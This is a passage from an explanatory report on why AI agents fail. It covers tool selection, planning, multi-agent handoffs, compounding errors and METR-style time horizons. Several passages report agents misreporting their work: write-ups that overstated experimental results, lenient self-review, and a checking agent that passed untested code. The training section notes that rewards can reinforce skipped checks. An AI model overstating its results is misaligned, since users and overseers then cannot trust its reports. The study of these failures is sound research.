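The same weakness can lead to real errors when only one of the tools can do the job. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models a choice between a suitable tool and an unsuitable one, and sometimes added praise to the unsuitable one. In one task the agent had to handle a 300-megabyte file, and the tools had limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. Across four tasks with numerical limits like this, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsuitable tool from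 16% to 51%. For the larger GPT-5.4-mini, tested on two of the tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Wang separated numerical limits from region and language limits only after seeing the data, so the difference between them needs confirmation.

The name of a single argument can also affect which tool a model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the descriptions of 367,174 tools and found that 169 tools named "send_email" used 78 different sets of arguments. They then had five models from 2026 choose between two email tools that differed in one detail. When one tool's argument for the recipient's address was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the argument was named "receiver",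 they chose it in 35% to 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal code, while the user has supplied an email address. The effect disappeared when the argument had the same description in both tools.

Li, Qiao and Gao also found that a clear need can override these preferences. When the user wanted to copy in a second person and only one tool allowed that, all five models chose it every time, even when it was second on the list. But when that tool also used the name "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the remaining trials, they chose a tool that couldn't do what the user asked.

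The models in this experiment ran with reasoning off or set to a minimum, and chose a tool once without seeing any result. An agent that reasons first, or that notices its mistake after the call, might do better.

### Limits of the model or a badly designed tool set?

An agent may choose or use the wrong tool because the model isn't good enough at reading tool descriptions and matching them to requests, or because the people who built the tools made the right choice needlessly hard. Experiments can separate these two explanations by changing only the model or only the tools.

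In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave eight models the same 120 tasks, with 12 genuine tools and added decoys that each had a particular fault. For example, one decoy returned old data and another gave the weather for only one city. Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 called a decoy in 11 of its 360 attempts, GPT-5.2 in 110 and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 162. Averaged over the tasks, decoys made up 1.0% of Opus's tool calls and 37.8% of Llama's. Since every model faced the same decoys, this difference must come from the models.

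GPT-5.2 chose decoys far more often than Google's older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Decoys with inflated claims were the most effective against the larger models. When the task was to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called an "advanced" converter instead of the ordinary one. Such a choice may do no harm, so the figures probably overstate how often a decoy would make the result worse. Still, GPT-5.2's task completion rate fell by 11 percentage points when decoys were present, while neither of the two Claude models tested did significantly worse.

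A tool's design also affects how well the same model chooses. When Li, Qiao and Gao changed one argument name, the same models went from choosing reliably to making frequent errors on the same requests. In Wang's study, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials when the descriptions were in prose and praised the weaker tool. It did so in 84% without the praise, and in 88% when the tools' limits also appeared in separate fields.

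A better model and a better tool set can therefore often prevent the same error. But when the context lacks the information needed to choose correctly, the error is due to the tool set, not the model. Suppose an airline has one tool that refunds a customer's card and another that issues a voucher, and both have the description "compensates the customer". No model could tell them apart without trying one, which might send the wrong compensation. One of Anand and Chattaraj's decoys worked this way, because its description didn't mention that the tool required authorisation. A model that avoided it was lucky or cautious, so avoiding it is weak evidence of how well the model reads descriptions.

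Poor tool descriptions are common in practice. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, which are programs that make tools available to agents. It found repeated tool names at a rate of 73%, and thousands of cases in which a description misstated an argument's meaning or didn't explain what the tool returns. Better models won't reliably prevent errors caused by a false or missing description, but the tool's developer can prevent many of them by correcting a few lines of text.

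## Why do agents make bad plans and keep to them?

An agent with good, clearly described tools can still fail because it takes steps in the wrong order, leaves one out, or continues with an approach that no longer leads to the goal. These are planning errors, whether or not the agent writes its plan down.

Sometimes the agent misreads the goal. For example, a customer asks which of her trips she could cancel for free, and the agent starts cancelling them. At other times the agent understands the goal but puts the steps in the wrong order or leaves out a prerequisite. An agent moving a customer from a Thursday flight to a Friday one may give up the Thursday seat first, then find that the Friday flight is full.

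An agent can also start with a sound plan and fail to revise it. Suppose the booking record shows that the airline has cancelled the Thursday flight, which entitles the customer to a refund. The agent may still charge her for the change. Finally, an agent can stop too early, for example after cancelling one of two trips, or fail to stop at all. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate an average profit from a file. It found the right figure within a few turns, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier.

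### Which planning errors are most common?

To measure planning separately from execution, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, wrote 4,209 test cases in 22 fields. In 1,109 of them, the model must write a complete plan, including every tool call, before it sees any result. In another 900, it receives a partly finished trajectory and chooses the next one to three actions. Another language model judges whether the plan would work, and accepts routes that differ from the reference answer. It also looks for six kinds of error, and a single plan can contain several. The table shows how often GPT-5 made each one:

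| Error | Complete plans | Next actions |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Leaving out part of the task or stopping early | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Breaking an instruction or condition | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Misunderstanding what a tool does | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Inventing facts or results | 3.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 wrote correct plans most often of the 12 models tested, at 74.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 71.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 64.1%. Gemini 3 Pro did best at choosing the next actions, at 80.1%. All 12 models did worse on complete plans than on next actions, and the gap was very large for older models such as GPT-4o, which got 57.6% of the next actions right but only 19.5% of the complete plans. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

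In complete plans, the strongest models most often failed by breaking one of the stated conditions, and they rarely misunderstood what the user wanted. A complete plan has to satisfy every condition without any feedback, and each extra step is another chance to break one. Even with feedback from earlier steps, every model became less accurate when it had to choose three actions instead of one. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten irrelevant tools, GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its score for next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

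Some tasks have no workable plan, and the agent should decline them. In 400 deliberately impossible cases, GPT-5 declined 80% of those with contradictory conditions but 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 16% of the cases in which the researchers had removed a necessary tool. A model can read a contradiction in the text, but it can easily fill a gap with an assumption, much as models fill in missing tool arguments.

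Improving an agent's plan may improve its results only a little. In a test on 200 tasks from τ²-bench, Gemini 3 Pro criticised GPT-4o's plans and GPT-4o revised them once. The share of correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average task reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. A sound first plan is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for completing a task. The outcome also depends heavily on what the agent does once it starts getting results.

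### Why agents don't return to a workable route

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated retail business with 327 tasks and 1,665 tools. On each turn the agent searches for tools, calls one it has found, or gives its final answer. Every task requires at least five calls, and some calls use the results of others as inputs. For instance, one tool might find a customer's order number, and another might use that number to look up a refund. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%.

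The researchers counted a call as progress if it produced a new value needed for at least one workable route. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made an unproductive call, and never made progress again. Across the four models analysed, the agent made further progress after an unproductive call in only 3.0% of failed runs.

For 78.0% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. In *Hell or High Water*, by contrast, over half of the failures happened because the right tool never appeared in the search results. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts calls and the other counts failed tasks, but they suggest that better search would solve only part of the problem.

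The models chose poorly partly because they favoured tools they had found recently. About three-quarters of the unproductive calls used such a tool, while the useful one had often appeared more than two searches earlier. Forgetting earlier tools doesn't fully explain the poor choices, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool appeared again in recent search results after the agent had gone off course, and the agent still often failed to choose it.

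Liu and colleagues then made the agents' routes fail on purpose. They blocked some of the tools that a task needed and put substitutes in their place, always leaving at least one workable route. If the agent needed a tool that gives the status of a refund, the substitute could do one of three things:

- return an error message, such as "endpoint unavailable"
- return a wrong value with no warning, such as "tuna" for the refund status
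- do a related but different job, such as giving the status of the order

When only one workable route remained, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to about 30%. When the only remaining route was the longest one, it fell to 11.4%.

Wrong values returned without a warning did the most damage. After receiving one, GPT-5.4 tried to use it in a later call 55.9% of the time, whereas no model tried to use an error message this way. The agents almost never called the tools that did a different job, presumably because the descriptions made the difference clear. So an agent may keep to a bad plan because nothing it reads clearly shows that the plan has failed.

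Agents cope much better when the failure is obvious and a fix is easy to find. In the broken-tool cases of *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro switched to a suitable substitute more than three-quarters of the time. In those cases, the agent had to replace one step with a tool it could already see. In *PlanBench-XL*, it might have to abandon several steps and find a longer sequence to replace them.

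More time didn't help much either. In one experiment with blocked tools, researchers told the agent to keep exploring each time it was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than five percentage points, even though the message revealed that the answer was wrong.

These are artificial tasks in a single field, but agents have shown similar behaviour in open-ended research. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese version of a *Nature* report, describes a Princeton experiment that gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each of two research questions. The questions came from papers by human researchers, who gave the agent's work 2 and 1 out of 6.

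The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck in loops of errors. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it didn't backtrack but narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little. Some experts partly blame the harness and think tighter constraints would have helped. Two tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that newer agents may have more trouble abandoning a plan than avoiding loops.

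### Reporting success too soon

Before it stops, an agent has to judge whether it has reached its goal. If it judges its work too leniently, it tells the user it succeeded and stops while it could still fix the problem. A mistaken report of success is therefore a planning failure as well as a false statement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a recent example. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the agents' write-ups overstated the results.

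The Princeton agent also reviewed its own work too leniently, and it left much of its time and computing budget unused. Neither experiment shows why the agents overrated their work. They may have honestly misjudged it, or they may have learned in training to claim success, and either could produce the same write-up.

A failed run can end with the agent admitting failure, giving a wrong answer or still searching. In 77.3% of its failures in *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4 said it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told that every task was solvable. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was still searching at the end of 90.8% of its failed runs. (These figures exclude formatting failures.) GPT-5.4 gave up too early, but a user can deal with an admitted failure more easily than with a wrong answer that looks right.

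### What teams of agents add

Some systems divide a task among several agents, so that one plans, another writes code and another checks the result. This can introduce new errors, because information can get lost when one agent hands work to another, and each may rely on checks that none of them has done properly.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the login required a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor, and the login failed. In another, a team of agents wrote a chess program, and the agent checking it made sure that the code compiled but never tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

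Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks together made up about 17% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. Withholding information made up less than 1%. The most common single type, at about 16%, was needlessly repeating steps, which an agent working alone can also do. Many team failures are therefore ordinary agent failures. But even rare handoff errors matter. *AgentAsk* (2025), an audit of 824 logs, describes how one faulty message can ruin a whole team's work.

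Agents in a team are also supposed to catch each other's mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates among agents that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents kept to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, since a group that ends with the wrong answer can't have corrected its mistake.

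Comparisons between set-ups are more informative. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. The agents ran on open models, many of them small, so the rates may not apply to the best current models.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers need to know where a planning error began to prevent it. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) ran three agent systems with two models on 34 programming tasks, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and agreed on 19 causes of failure, grouped under planning, carrying out the plan and producing the final response.

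One of their cases shows how hard it can be to decide what to blame for a failure. An agent looked up a value in a table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result, and kept failing until it ran out of attempts. One could blame the untidy table, the agent's assumption about the name, or its failure to list the actual column names after the first error.

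*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends identifying, in such cases, the earliest failure that materially changed the agent's path to success, then asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. In one of its examples, one planning error causes four visible defects. A developer who counted these as four separate problems might repair each one without correcting the plan.

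An agent's first mistake isn't always the one that makes it fail, because the agent may correct it. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the decisive error, the one that best explains the failure. To test how well software can find it, they took successful runs and made them fail by inserting faults of ten kinds, such as ignoring an instruction or stopping too soon. This gave them 303 failed runs with a known cause.

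When GPT-5.1 read each trajectory as a whole, it identified the exact step 3.6% of the time and the kind of fault 18.2% of the time. The researchers' tool, which organises the trajectory into a graph and checks for each kind of fault separately, raised these figures to 31.4% and 45.9%.

### What failure taxonomies cannot show

People also disagree about causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that led to failure in 289 trajectories. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of the right strategy. An expert who thinks the agent should have searched the web first will blame a step that another expert considers reasonable.

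Training annotators can make them agree more often. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators who had practised with shared guidance, and who each had to pick a single step, all chose the same one 73.9% of the time. Their agreement partly reflects the shared rules, so it doesn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure.

The same applies to the 14 types of Cemri and colleagues. Three annotators labelled 15 trajectories and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This high score means that people can apply the labels consistently, though the sample was small and a language model labelled most of the other trajectories. But a label such as "step repetition" describes a symptom, and an agent may repeat a step because it has lost part of the conversation, misread a result, or was never told when to stop.

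The counts also depend on the list of failure types and on who does the counting. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 39 of 50 sampled failures didn't fit any of Cemri and colleagues' types. For *MASIF* (2026), two people checked 45 trajectories that a language model had already searched for hidden failures. Together they found 21 more, but only five were spotted by both people. Any figure for the percentage of agents' failures caused by planning is therefore much less exact than it sounds.

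Another weakness of many taxonomies is that they cover only failed runs. Pitre and colleagues found errors in nine out of ten successful debates, so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that the error caused the failure. Stronger evidence comes from changing one thing and rerunning the agent enough times to rule out ordinary variation between runs. *PlanBench-XL* ran this kind of experiment when it blocked tools but kept the tasks and models the same, so the fall in GPT-5.4's accuracy was due to the blocking.

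## How do small errors add up over a long task?

An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail most of its long tasks, because each step is another chance to make an error that it never repairs. The risk grows faster when the error rate per step is higher, when one error makes the next more likely, and when the agent can't undo the damage.

### The compounding formula

If each step goes wrong with probability e, steps are independent, and any error ruins the whole task, then the agent gets all n steps right with probability (1 − e)^n. The chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do for pass^k.

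| Step error rate | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives almost the same chance of success as 0.1% over 1,000 steps. When the error rate e is small, the formula gives a chance of completing n steps very close to exp(−en), so success depends on en, the average number of errors per task. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, an agent could make errors on only about one step in 100,000.

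Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in March 2023 to argue against language models themselves, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive means that the model produces each token from the ones before it.) He reasoned that if each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

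The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that e must be large. Real tasks are finite, and a model that writes 100,000 tokens will succeed about half the time if each token has a 1 in 144,000 chance of being fatally wrong. Many odd token choices are also harmless, such as writing "alice" instead of "Alice" in a search. The argument also holds only if errors are independent, occur at a constant rate, and can't be corrected.

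### Do steps fail independently and for good?

If steps were independent, an error on one would not change the chance of an error on another. In practice, errors cluster on certain tasks, as they did in the Thinkingbox tests, even among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

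When errors cluster in certain tasks, the formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds at long ones. Suppose an agent makes errors on 2% of steps in half of its tasks and makes none in the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step. At that rate, the formula predicts that the agent will almost never complete a 1,000-step task, but it completes about half of them.

An agent's ability to repair its errors matters even more. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps contain an error that lasts. Applying the formula to that lower rate gives a success rate of about 37% over 1,000 steps, instead of 0.004%. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says agents can complete longer tasks than before mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

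Some mistakes can't be undone. A coding agent can rewrite a faulty function after a test fails, but an airline's AI agent that cancels the wrong trip may be unable to restore the booking because someone else has taken the seat. Saving checkpoints and rolling back to them can make some otherwise fatal errors repairable.

The step error rate isn't constant during a task either. To see how it changes, researchers need a task in which they can check every step.

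### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed such a task to separate execution, which is carrying out a plan, from making the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers supplied one or more of these words, and the model had to look up their values and add them to a running total. Because the researchers provided both the plan (the list of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), any failure had to come from execution.

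"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" starts from the same formula as LeCun but draws a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At 98% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 34 steps. At 99% it can complete 69, and at 99.5% it can complete 138. Each improvement halves the error rate and so roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, even though gains of one point and then half a point would look like slowing progress on a benchmark of single steps.

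The experiment also showed that a model can be almost perfect on a single step and still make mistakes over a longer task. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, most of them got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have completed 68 turns without a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones from the same family, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

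Reasoning before answering made a far greater difference. When the researchers put all the words into a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. The researchers then looked for the longest list that each leading model of 2025 could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
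| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps |

If the compounding formula holds here, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Their accuracy per step would then differ by only about 0.04 percentage points, even though GPT-5 could complete a list five times as long.

This task is artificial, and an agent with a code tool could do it perfectly with a one-line program. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which have many possible actions and may have several correct plans.

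### Do errors cause more errors?

Accuracy in the running-sum task fell with each successive turn. The growing length of the text alone might have caused this, but the models' earlier mistakes might also have made new ones more likely. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written, in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

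When the record contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect on turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But the models made more errors as the researchers put more errors into the record, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing the size of the model didn't eliminate the effect. A likely cause is that models learn in training to produce a plausible continuation, and after a series of wrong totals the plausible continuation is another wrong total.

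Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains these models to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that the software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. The second explanation is supported by the fact that models without reasoning also improved when given only the most recent turns. Removing earlier turns suits a task in which only the latest total matters, but an agent handling a refund needs to keep track of what the customer said ten messages ago.

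Telling the models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. It helped some Gemma models at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

The same problem seems to occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed attempts from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the simulated household chores of ALFWorld. They admit that deciding which steps in these tasks were correct is a matter of judgement. Repetition also doesn't prove self-conditioning, since it can have other causes.

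The error rate per step can also jump suddenly. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested more than 100 model versions on counting identical symbols, such as a long row of the letter "a". The models counted exactly up to a limit and then abruptly started guessing, often giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. A small constant error rate would have made the counts drift gradually from the truth. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 symbols and soon began to answer 60 whatever the true count was.

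Unlike in the running-sum task, reasoning helped little or not at all here. This may be because identical symbols give a model nothing to help it keep its place. A model's accuracy on short lists would not predict the collapse, so it is risky to test an agent on 20-step tasks and use the formula to predict how it will do on 200-step ones.

### Linear or exponential?

People who argue about compounding errors often disagree because they are measuring different things. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 separate refunds, with an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The expected number of errors grows linearly with the number of refunds and reaches ten, while the chance of having made no errors falls exponentially to 0.004%. Because the refunds are separate, the airline has about ten problems to fix. If the agent were instead doing 1,000 steps of one calculation, the result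 would almost certainly be wrong.

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) analyse total error mathematically. They give each response to a tool query a distortion score from 0 to 1, based on how far its facts and meaning depart from the correct ones, and add up the scores over T steps. They conclude that the total grows linearly, and they rule out exponential failure.

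The linear limit follows from the definition, because a sum of T numbers that are each at most 1 can't exceed T. The theorem's main contribution is to limit how far a single run is likely to depart from the average. An error could in principle affect everything that follows, which would make some runs far worse than others. Fan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total is very unlikely to differ from its expected value by more than an amount proportional to √T. If a task becomes 100 times as long, the expected distortion grows about 100-fold but the typical deviation grows only tenfold, so long runs become relatively more predictable.

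The proof uses a martingale, a sequence of estimates in which the best forecast of the next estimate is the current one. Here, each estimate is the expected final distortion given everything that has happened so far. Every new response changes the estimate, and the proof has to show that no single response can change it by more than a fixed amount. A standard inequality then limits how far these changes can add up in one direction.

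Fan and colleagues limit the effect of a single response by assuming that its influence shrinks by a factor β with each further step, that it directly affects at most B later queries, and that βB is less than 1. For example, if each response affects two later queries and β is 0.4, then βB is 0.8 and an error's effects die out. If β is 0.6, then βB is 1.2, so the proof no longer applies and errors might multiply. Going back to an authoritative source also stops errors from spreading, and they found that doing so about every nine steps was enough.

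Their tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, matched the predictions. But a wrong reservation ID can continue to affect the task for as long as the agent uses it, and self-conditioning can also make old errors affect later steps. The theorem also offers little reassurance when one wrong step ruins the task, because total distortion can be low even if the agent gets a crucial detail wrong, such as the amount of a refund.

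### How long a task can agents complete?

In most real work, nobody can count the steps in advance or say when each one is correct, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In its standard method, skilled people do the tasks first, and the times of their successful attempts set each task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates success rate to task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%.

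These horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If the number of steps is proportional to the human working time, each doubling means agents have halved their rate of unrepaired errors.

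A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Each task is supposed to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR would count 27 separate one-hour jobs as a one-hour task done 27 times.

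The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the recorded human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are particularly hard to time. In January 2026, METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

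### What a 27-hour horizon implies for reliable work

Few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task it can complete with 80% or 99% reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. This is the compounding formula with minutes of human work in place of steps.

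An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would have a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. It would complete 25% of 54-hour tasks, because 54 hours is two half-lives. In general, the task length that an agent completes with probability p is its half-life multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). For p = 0.8 this factor is 0.322, which gives 8.7 hours for this agent. For p = 0.99 it is 0.0145, which gives 23 minutes.

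METR's published 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR's figure was 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. The gap was wider for GPT-5. Its 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, which reports both METR figures. At the same ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of between five and seven hours.

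Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the risk of failure per minute is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. The horizon at success rate p is then the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k). For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two models give very different results:

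| Success rate | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

With falling risk, the agent completes more of the very long tasks (35% of 54-hour tasks instead of 25%) but makes more errors on short ones. The Weibull curve behind these figures may also be wrong, since METR's own curve fits the data slightly better. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

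A falling risk seems to contradict the running-sum experiment, in which models without reasoning made more errors as they went on, but the apparent fall may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. METR's data show only whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong. Even if the risk per minute were constant within each task, the longest tasks that agents complete would tend to be the ones with a low risk, and the average curve would flatten. Mixing could also help explain why people's success rates fall more slowly with task length than agents' do, since METR's human results combine people of different ability. People may also be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

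The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 30-minute horizon would complete 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks, but their results suggest that the two success rates would be much closer together. The half-life model's estimate of a 23-minute horizon at 99% success falls within this range, where a small change in the required success rate could shift the horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes.

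If the half-life model were right and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about 22 months after they first did so with 50% reliability. With k = 0.6, the gap would be about three years. Both estimates assume that horizons at high reliability grow as fast as those at 50%. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

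Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter than those on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, an extrapolation from METR's results put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon Naam derived for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about nine minutes). Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, which is much higher than METR's own results suggest. But 12 minutes is also far below the four to nine hours that the two models above give for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower an agent's measured horizon even if the agent made no mistakes.

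## How far can training and better design lower the error rate?

Developers can prevent an agent's errors by training the model to make better choices, or by redesigning the software around it to give it fewer chances to make bad ones. Successive models have roughly halved some failure rates within a year, but a few kinds of error have become more common. Design changes usually affect a narrower range of errors than training does, but they can eliminate some of them.

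### What training rewards

Language models first learn to predict text, which teaches them what a tool call looks like but gives them little practice in completing tasks. Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The model attempts a task, such as processing a refund for a simulated airline, many times. A program scores each attempt, often by comparing the final database with the correct one. The training software then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

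The result depends on what the program scores. If it scores only the final database, an agent that cancels a trip without checking eligibility gets the same score as one that checked, provided the trip happens to qualify, so training reinforces both behaviors.

Rare errors are also hard to train away. Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and adjust the model only when their scores differ. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 attempts and the software compares ten attempts at a time. Only about one group in 1,000 will contain a failure, and the other 999 will leave the model unchanged. Developers can write harder tasks on which the model fails more often, but this helps only if the hard tasks cause the same errors as the easy ones.

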